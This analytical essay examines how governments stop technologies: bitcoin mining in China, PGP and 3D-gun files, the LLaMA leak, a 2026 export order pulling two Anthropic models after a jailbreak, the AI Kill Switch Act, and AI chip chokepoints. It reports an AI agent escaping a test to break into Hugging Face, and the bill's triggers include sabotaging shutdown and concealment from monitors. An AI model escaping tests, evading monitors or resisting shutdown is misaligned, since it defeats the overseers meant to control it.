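Much of the revival seems to have taken place in Xinjiang, a vast, thinly populated region in the north-west. A miner there told Reuters that mining used energy that could not be sent elsewhere and that new projects were under construction, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban*. But most of the evidence for Xinjiang comes from industry sources. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) noted that public data did not break China down by region, and it could not confirm rumours of police raids there.

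### The Xinjiang closures of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, inspections in Xinjiang raised fears of a new nationwide crackdown. Jack Kong, who runs the chip company Nano Labs, wrote on 15 December that global hashrate had dropped by about 100 EH/s in a day. He estimated that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. Several news outlets repeated his figures.

TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* compared them with data from individual pools. Two pools that mainly serve North America had the largest drops, together losing about 200 EH/s while a cold snap was forcing American miners to cut their power use. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s, but they have members around the world. By 17 December the combined total was only about 20 EH/s below its earlier level, and SpiderPool accounted for most of the lasting loss.

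Hashrate Index also put the loss at 20 EH/s, lowering its estimate for China from 145 to 125 EH/s. In the same update, Philpot repeated the figure of 400,000 machines. That figure is hard to reconcile with such a small loss, because each machine would have run at only half the speed of those Marathon was installing in 2021. Either the machines were very old or there were far fewer of them.

The inspections may have taken even more than 20 EH/s offline. TheEnergyMag thought some miners might have switched off voluntarily during the inspections and quietly restarted afterwards. Litecoin, a smaller currency, lost about a fifth of its hashrate and had not recovered when the article appeared.

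China's estimated hashrate has continued to fall in 2026, dropping 8% between the first and third quarters. Philpot attributes this to enforcement in Xinjiang, but bitcoin's price had halved since October 2025, and miners everywhere were switching off old machines. The world's hashrate fell 12% over the same period, so China's share rose slightly. Any effect of enforcement after January is too small to see in these figures.

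### Tolerance or lack of control

Liu Honglin, a Chinese lawyer, told Reuters that the authorities "simply cannot stop such activities completely". He is probably right about small sites with their own generators, but mining on the present scale would be hard to hide from everyone who could stop it.

According to Philpot's figures, modern machines use 14 to 17 joules per trillion guesses, so 115 EH/s requires between 1.6 and 2 gigawatts, and more if some of the machines are old. Even if miners split that equally among a thousand sites, each would use as much power as well over a thousand households. For most of these sites, someone at a power company or in local government must know about the customer or could find out.

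China could also have done more to restrict the supply of mining machines. The *SoK* survey noted that the four companies that make most of them are all Chinese. One of these, Canaan, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to company filings that Reuters cited. Some buyers may have sent the machines abroad, but a government determined to end mining would have had good reason to check whether they did.

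The central government has not relaxed its rules. A notice of February 2026 repeated that authorities were to close existing mines and prevent new ones, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). The notice also called for restrictions on selling mining machines within China (CryptoSlate, *Crypto Law Profile*, 2026). The tolerance seems to be mainly local. TheEnergyMag reported that miners in remote parts of Xinjiang were left alone as long as they kept a low profile, and that boasting about their mines on social media may have prompted the December inspections.

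Local tolerance of mining persists because the people at the control point profit from it. The bank that held Frederick Campbell's gold lost little by refusing him, but a power company with surplus electricity in a remote region loses income if it turns miners away. Beijing can have a mine disconnected when it sends inspectors, but after they leave, the company still has electricity that it cannot sell to anyone else.

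## Orders to withdraw files that had already been copied

A bitcoin mine needs electricity for as long as it runs, so whoever controls the supply can stop it at any time. But anyone who has downloaded a published computer file no longer needs the publisher and can make further copies, each as good as the original.

The American government tried to contain the encryption program PGP in the 1990s and the design files for a printable gun in 2013. In 2023 the technology company Meta tried to recall the leaked weights of its LLaMA models. In each case, people had already copied the files. None of these was an order to a whole industry, but a government that wanted to stop the use of published AI models would face the same difficulty.

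### PGP and the Customs Service

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department.

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) to encrypt email. He hurried to finish it in 1991 because a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that the government should be able to read anyone's encrypted messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a later court case, he said he gave PGP away so that it would spread widely before anyone could outlaw it. According to his *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he sent it to a couple of friends on 5 June 1991, and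 it was on the internet the next day. He maintained that he had not posted it there himself (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996).

Customs agents first telephoned Phil Zimmermann in February 1993, 20 months after the release of his encryption program PGP, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. By then volunteers around the world had helped him produce a much better second version, in ten foreign languages. A grand jury investigated, prosecutors subpoenaed his email records, and agents questioned him at an airport near Washington when he returned from a speaking tour.

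The investigation could frighten people in the United States but could not remove the copies abroad. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, thanked several of the volunteers by name but left out Hal Finney, an American. Zimmermann later added a note explaining that Finney had lived "within easy reach of US prosecutors".

In January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the case without giving a reason. Zimmermann's lawyer suggested some possible reasons in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or the government might have feared a court ruling that posting a file on an American site was not an export, or that the export rules were unconstitutional. The lawyer also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal.

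By then, according to Zimmermann, PGP had become the usual way to encrypt email worldwide. He believes the investigation made it more popular. That is plausible, but PGP was free and had little competition, so it might have spread just as far without the publicity.

### Source code in a bookshop

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, then convert it into object code that a computer can run. The export rules covered encryption source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book, so Zimmermann and MIT Press printed all of PGP's source code in a typeface that scanners could read. A buyer abroad could scan the pages and convert the code into a working program.

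*Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, by the book's editor, describes what followed. On 24 January 1995 the publisher sent proofs to the State Department and asked it to confirm that the book needed no licence. In February Prior learned that the review should take 20 to 30 days. He called every week or two, but by 6 June he still had no decision, and the publisher shipped the book to customers in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. (Zimmermann dates publication to March.) On 6 June an official told Prior that the Commerce Department was content, but that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted the book controlled. The government never replied in writing or tried to stop the sales.

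Zimmermann's company also published the source code of the next major version in books. Antonomasia (1997) reported in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, an August message to a cryptography mailing list, that people in Europe had scanned the books back into source code. This was displacement to a legal method.

### A licence to publish

The government could have tried to close this gap, and had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or preventing publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists internal memos in which Justice Department lawyers warned that the arms-export rules restricted too much protected speech.

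Daniel Bernstein brought the case that tested this. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four printed pages. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in February 1995.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two judges to one. The majority held that source code is a form of expression because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, who had no deadline,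 and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The decision did not rule out every restriction on publishing code. Earlier cases suggested that the government could block a publication if it proved that the damage to the nation would be direct, immediate and irreparable, but it had not argued this about Snuffle. The judges also gave no opinion on object code, which is harder to defend as communication between people.

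The court withdrew the decision that autumn so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued on 14 January, allowed people to put encryption source code on the internet without a review if they told the government where it was. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, were still illegal, but posting code where anyone could download it would not count as knowingly supplying them. Bernstein thought the new rules were still too strict. A judge dismissed his case in 2003 after the government said it would no longer enforce parts of the rules, as McCullagh (2003) reported.

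The Commerce Department later dropped its controls on much published encryption software in object code as well. In a passage quoted by Visual Compliance, it reasoned that anyone could download such software once it was public.

### What the export rules delayed

Although PGP spread abroad, the export rules slowed the spread of encryption. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by an expert committee, found that delay was one of the rules' two main purposes and that they had partly achieved it. The rules worked because the United States accounted for more than half of the world's sales of information technology. Its large software companies needed the government's approval to sell abroad, and few foreign competitors built encryption into general-purpose products.

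Netscape sold a version of its web browser with strong encryption in shops, but foreigners could download the version on its website, so that version's encryption had to be weak enough to export. It used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Downloading was so convenient that the weak version became the more common one even in the United States.

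Determined users had other options. A survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign, and major powers used their own systems. But most companies wanted encryption inside software they already used, from a supplier who would support it, and the rules affected those suppliers. The committee admitted that it could not tell how much of the delay the rules had caused, because few Americans used encryption either, even though they were free to.

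The rules also restrained people who were careful to obey them. Most sites that offered Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of computer users, removed all of its encryption code. This made Kerberos harder to use for checking identity, even though the rules were more lenient about software that did only that.

### Three days in May 2013

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group led by the American law student Cody Wilson, posted the files for a 3D-printable plastic handgun. The State Department wrote to Wilson on 8 May. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, it claimed that publishing these files and nine others violated the arms-export rules that Customs had suspected Zimmermann of breaking. In the letter, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, the department told Wilson to treat the files as controlled until it reached a final decision. Wilson complied, and New Hampshire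 Public Radio's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013) reported the site's closure on 9 May.

Three days was fast for a department that had kept MIT Press waiting for more than four months. But people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in the first two days. That is a count of downloads, not of people or finished guns, and it seems to have come from the group itself. Even if the true number was a tenth as large, the department could not have traced everyone who had a copy.

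The letter reached the publisher, who was in the United States and whose name and address were known. Other copies were harder to remove. Popular Science (2013) reported that many of the downloads had gone through Mega, a file host based in New Zealand, and that the file-sharing site Pirate Bay also had copies. The department would have needed New Zealand's help or Mega's cooperation to remove the copies on Mega. Closing Pirate Bay would not have deleted its users' copies, because users of a file-sharing network pass files directly to each other. A search engine can stop listing the pages that offer a file, which makes the file harder to find but does not delete it. Wilson said he would remove the files from his own servers, but that removing them from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard".

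The order had more effect on files that the group had not yet published. Defense Distributed and a gun-rights organisation sued the department and asked the courts to suspend the restriction while the case continued. A lower court refused, and the Fifth Circuit (2016), another federal appeals court, upheld the refusal because the lower court had been entitled to put national security first. The judges pointed out that any files posted in the meantime "would remain online essentially forever" (quoted in 600 Camp, *Have gun, will enjoin*, 2016). The group could still publish later if it won the case, but nobody could undo publication if the restriction were lifted and the group then lost.

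*The Right to Share Arms?* mocked this reasoning because the 2013 files were already online and would stay there. The objection is fair for those files, but the court was right about new ones. Lawfare noted that the court did not decide whether the files were protected speech or whether posting them was an export.

The federal case ended in a settlement, but some states continued to restrict the files. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action if the group kept publishing files for the state's residents (Courthouse News Service, *Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code*, 2026). The state then made it a crime to distribute such files to people without a gun manufacturer's licence (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, *Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026).

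The group challenged these measures too, and on 12 February 2026 it lost in a third federal appeals court, the Third Circuit. The judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the group had not given enough facts to show that its own code expressed anything, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August, more than 13 years after the files began circulating, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code.

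### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. The weights of the largest model were 65 billion numbers. Researchers could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case, according to CyberScoop. Applicants had to agree not to use the models commercially. Meta gave successful applicants copies of the weights, so it depended on every one of them to keep the files private.

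A week later, somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from each other's computers. More links soon appeared, and somebody asked Meta to add one to its project page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Other users uploaded copies to GitHub and to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Meta sent takedown requests.

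Takedown requests can work against companies such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which have staff, lawyers and a reason to avoid copyright disputes. Meta's requests made LLaMA harder to find for people who only looked on well-known sites, but they could not reach people who had already downloaded the weights or were sharing them through BitTorrent, where no single company stored the file. The licence also discouraged businesses from using the leaked weights, since a company that built a product on them risked a lawsuit. Neither the requests nor the licence mattered much to hobbyists or to anyone already willing to break the law.

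A recall would be harder today because developers, including Meta, now deliberately publish the weights of far stronger models. The owner of such a model has no reason to send takedown requests, the host has permission to store it, and many businesses use it lawfully. A government that wanted to withdraw it would first have to outlaw publishing, storing and using it, and then find many more copies than Meta had to.

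### Before the first download

Every gold coin that an owner handed in during 1933 left one fewer in private hands, but deleted copies of a file can be replaced. If 100,000 people have downloaded a file and an order persuades 99.9% of them to delete it, any one of the remaining 100 can supply everyone else again. The authority also can't check whether somebody who claims to have deleted the file has kept another copy. Before the file is released, the authority may need to stop only one publisher.

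Even after a file has been copied, an order to withdraw it can take it off popular sites, deter companies from using it, and perhaps discourage its author from improving it. Like Prohibition, such an order is more useful for reducing a harm that grows with the number of users than for preventing a disaster that one user could cause, although someone who copies a large AI model still needs the hardware to run it.

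In the United States, the best time to stop a file from spreading is before publication, but that is also when free-speech law protects publishers most. The government may have to prove, before anyone has used the file, that publishing it would directly cause grave harm. A licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and access to a judge would have a better chance in court than the rules Bernstein challenged. AI weights may get less protection than source code because a person can't read billions of numbers as an explanation, but neither the Bernstein nor the New Jersey decision dealt with weights. With a hosted model, the government has no copies to recall, and in June 2026 it stopped two of Anthropic's hosted models by applying export controls.

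To act before a release, the authorities also have to know it is coming. Bernstein alerted them by asking for permission, and he then spent years in court. Customs did not call Zimmermann, who had not asked, until PGP had been spreading for 20 months. A single programmer could write either program at home without attracting attention. Training one of the most capable AI models takes far more time and equipment, so a government has longer to notice and fewer developers to watch.

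## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, received a letter from the US Commerce Department restricting foreigners' access to its two newest models. By about 10 p.m. customers everywhere had lost access to both. The halt was nearly as fast as the grounding of civil aircraft in 2001, but it covered only two models from one company, both three days old.

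### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were two versions of one hosted model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company supplied Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable was for general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them.

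A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards, often by wording a request in an unexpected way. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found one for Fable and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

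Some news reports said that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models, a deadline that came from a telephone call rather than the letter. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. The models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. The letter containing the legal order arrived nearly three hours later and took effect immediately.

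It is less clear whether the 1 p.m. call was the first warning. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the call. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed the jailbreak with Anthropic that morning and only later called it a national security threat.

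According to the text quoted by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence, until further notice, to supply either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The term covers anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. The letter did not bar Americans at home from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order therefore stopped more activity than it covered, unlike the orders against gold and alcohol, which had stopped less.

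The models returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign employees. The letter kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Federal officials reopened the banks in 1933 in much the same way, starting with those they had approved.

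On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable went back on general sale the next day, after about 18 days offline.

### The dispute over the danger

The first letter did not specify the danger. It cited a rule about technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this odd.

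David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the government's case in public. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some software and repair the flaws, and that the demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known. When the company later tested other models on the same material, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried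 could do that too, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. But the tests do not fully resolve the government's concern, because they show only that this jailbreak gave users nothing special, and a later one could give them more. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities.

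How much the halt achieved depends on the disputed question of what the danger was. Withdrawing Fable prevented nothing if the danger was the behaviour in Amazon's report, because anyone who wanted that behaviour could get it from another model. But if the danger was the hacking ability behind Fable's safeguards, officials believed that users couldn't get it elsewhere, because no other model had reached that level.

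The fix was small compared with the halt. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

### Why the halt took only hours

Anthropic said Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, but it was a hosted model, so none of them had a copy. Anthropic only had to make the servers stop responding to requests to cut off every user.

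One critic compared the order to the government's failed attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The legal tools were similar, but people who had downloaded the encryption program PGP could keep using it whatever happened to its author.

Anthropic also sold access to the models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At the launch, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), announced that it was offering Fable through two separate services. At 9:26 p.m. on 12 June, about four hours after the letter arrived, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notice. The resellers could have been a source of leakage, but there were only three, all large American companies with little to gain from defying the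 Commerce Department over one product. Amazon had also raised the alarm originally.

The government also needed few people to agree. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company at once by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The letter came little more than a day after Jassy's call.

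Anthropic's willingness to comply also mattered. By the officials' account, it refused a request on Friday morning to withdraw Fable and let the 90-minute deadline pass. It obeyed the letter within hours, although it thought the letter was a mistake. The servers and staff were the same all day, so the legal order must have made the difference. Export-control violations can lead to criminal charges. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

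Complying also caused fairly little disruption. Few customers could have come to depend on a model in three days, and all of Anthropic's older models stayed online. In its notice, AWS told customers they could keep using one of them, Opus 4.8, "in full confidence".

### What the June order did not test

A developer that wanted to resist would have had legal arguments. The Commerce Department had said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. In late June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department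 lifted the controls about a week later. If Anthropic had gone to court on the first night and kept the models running, the government would have had to turn to a judge or to the companies that supplied the computing power. Turning to the suppliers might have worked quickly against Anthropic, which rents much of its capacity, but less well against a developer that owns its data centres.

The order did little to stop use inside the company. It barred foreign employees from the models, but American employees could still use them, and some evidently did. During the two weeks after the withdrawal, Anthropic compared other models with Fable and trained and tested the new classifier. Researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards. It was sensible to let this work continue, because somebody had to work on the problem. But if officials feared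 what the model might do by itself, rather than what customers might do with it, cutting off customers would have left the danger in place. A halt to internal use is also harder to confirm than a halt to a hosted service, which customers notice immediately, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's staff are still running a model.

Rival developers did not have to stop anything either. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other existing models a threat, though any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider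 release.

Holding back a new model is easier than withdrawing a released one, because no customers have built anything on the new model yet. The government seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In August, it reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name.

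The Commerce Department could easily send letters to the whole industry, since only a handful of American companies develop the most capable hosted models. The effects would differ from those in June, when anyone who lost Fable could switch to Opus 4.8 or to another company's model. If all of these models stopped together, businesses and public services would have no comparable American replacement, and they would soon ask for exemptions, as banks' customers and crop dusters did in earlier emergencies. Users could also turn to foreign services, which the letters would not bind. The eighteen-day withdrawal was too short to show how many would do so.

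### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, six weeks after the June letter, House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill written specifically for such shutdowns. The immediate trigger was a break-in at Hugging Face by an AI agent that had escaped from a test at OpenAI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

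The bill is not law, and in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September Senator John Kennedy was planning a separate bill that would also require a shutdown mechanism, but senators in both parties expected no progress on any AI bill at the time, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

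The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the secretary of homeland security 90 days to issue rules requiring certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

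The secretary could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
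- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable, and the government feared that people would misuse it, so the bill probably would not have authorised the June order. The bill also allows orders only to "the covered entity at issue", so the secretary could halt individual services but not a whole industry. If one company's model caused a disaster, the secretary could stop that company's system but not similar systems elsewhere that had not yet done any harm.

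In some respects it goes further than the June letter. An order to stop inference could cover the company's own use as well as its customers'. The company would have to keep the weights and operating records and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to check, by inspecting the site if necessary. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

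The penalty for defying a shutdown order is up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, the minimum for the bill to apply. But a company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion could pay the maximum every day and still take in more than it paid. The department would also have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine. In an emergency, the attorney general's power under the bill to seek a court order would probably matter more.

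Another clause weakens the penalties further by excusing violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed when the government needed it might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the mechanism within that time.

### Who falls outside the bill

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. As those prices fall, a model can drop below the limit without changing. If they halved, computing that had been valued at $150 million would be valued at $75 million.

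A company must also meet three conditions. It must operate such a system or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. And together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The table applies these conditions to models above the computing limit.

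| Who | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer selling access to its own model | Yes | Meets all three conditions |
| Cloud company earning $500 million from another developer's model | Yes | An operator need not be the developer |
| New developer in its first year of sales | No | No revenue in the previous year |
| Developer that keeps its only model for internal use | No | Does not offer it to anyone |
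| Publisher of weights that hosts nothing | No | Does not run the model for others |
| Small companies hosting a published model | No | Each earns less than $500 million |
| University running its own copy for research | No | Exempt as academic use |

The revenue condition is a poor guide to danger. A start-up could release the world's most capable model in January, earn billions from it by the summer and remain outside the bill until the following year. It is also unclear how the condition applies to an established company's new model. If "such technology" means one particular model, Fable would not have brought Anthropic under the bill in June 2026, because it earned nothing in 2025. But Anthropic would presumably have qualified through its older models, and the duty to maintain a shutdown capability might then have covered Fable too.

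The same question arises for models that a company has not released. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But that condition appears in the definition of the company, not of the system, so a developer that qualifies through one model might also have to be able to shut down another that only its staff use. A court could read it either way. The exception for testing is also unclear. The bill describes red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exception arguably no longer covers a model that breaks out of a test, but this is not stated in the text.

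The gap is wider for published weights. If a publisher earned more than $500 million from hosting its own model, the bill would cover the publisher, and the secretary could order it to stop hosting the model. But people who had downloaded the weights could keep running their own copies. Thirty other companies might each earn $100 million by hosting the same model, for a total of $3 billion, and the bill would not cover any of them.

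The secretary would have to revise the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available, so a later rule might cover publishers that host nothing. Such a publisher could not comply, because the bill requires a company to be able to stop inference, and the publisher could not stop it on other people's machines. In practice, the rule would make large developers choose between hosting a model and not releasing it.

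## Stopping AI training through chips and data centres

The June 2026 order cut users off from a finished model. To keep developers from producing a more dangerous one, a government would have to stop training. A few companies dominate most of the stages between the chip factory and the finished training run. A government could order them to act, but at some stages an order would take years to have much effect. Better training methods are also reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

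### Who owns the world's AI chips

*AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million units, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Running the chips took over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

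Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about a quarter and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

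For a government that wants to send inspectors or cut the power, where AI chips are located matters more than who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. An order from the US government could therefore cover most of the world's AI compute without help from any other government.

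Some leading developers own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer cloud company with 850 megawatts of data centres, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. These suppliers could enforce a halt, but they earn a great deal from the activity they would have to stop.

An order covering only the leading developers would miss a lot of compute, since most compute probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta, for example, use many chips to recommend content and choose advertisements. The companies could switch some of those chips to training, so a lasting halt would have to cover chip owners as well as developers.

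### From the lithography machine to the power switch

Factories need lithography machines to print the circuit patterns of advanced chips onto silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the most advanced kind. *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could therefore cut off the supply of chips at its source. But chip factories already have many of these machines, so ordering ASML to stop selling them would at first only keep the factories from expanding.

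One company, Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It also makes processors for phones and personal computers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity in 2025. Closing the factories would stop the supply of AI chips, but most of the damage would fall on other electronics.

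Memory and packaging are narrower targets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly and is made by only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor through advanced packaging. Almost all of this memory and packaging goes into AI, and the four designers took more than 90% of each by value in 2025. A government that controlled either stage could stop AI chip production without disrupting the production of most phones. Customers would also struggle to find a substitute, because all three memory makers have sold nearly everything they can produce and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

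The United States has already used memory in this way against China. New export controls at the end of 2024 practically closed the Chinese market to all three suppliers, including the two in South Korea. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million units of the memory to Chinese customers, who were presumably stocking up. Anyone who expects a halt in chip production has the same reason to buy early.

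The four big designers are all American, so the US government could give them orders directly. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, so its sales records would show where many of the chips went. Chips already in production or in transit would keep reaching data centres for some months after an order.

Even a complete halt to production would leave the existing chips running. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total computing power grows at roughly the same rate, a halt would leave it at 40% of what it would otherwise have been after one year, and 16% after two. That would hinder a developer who needs a much larger training run than anyone has done before, but not one who can manage with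 the chips already installed.

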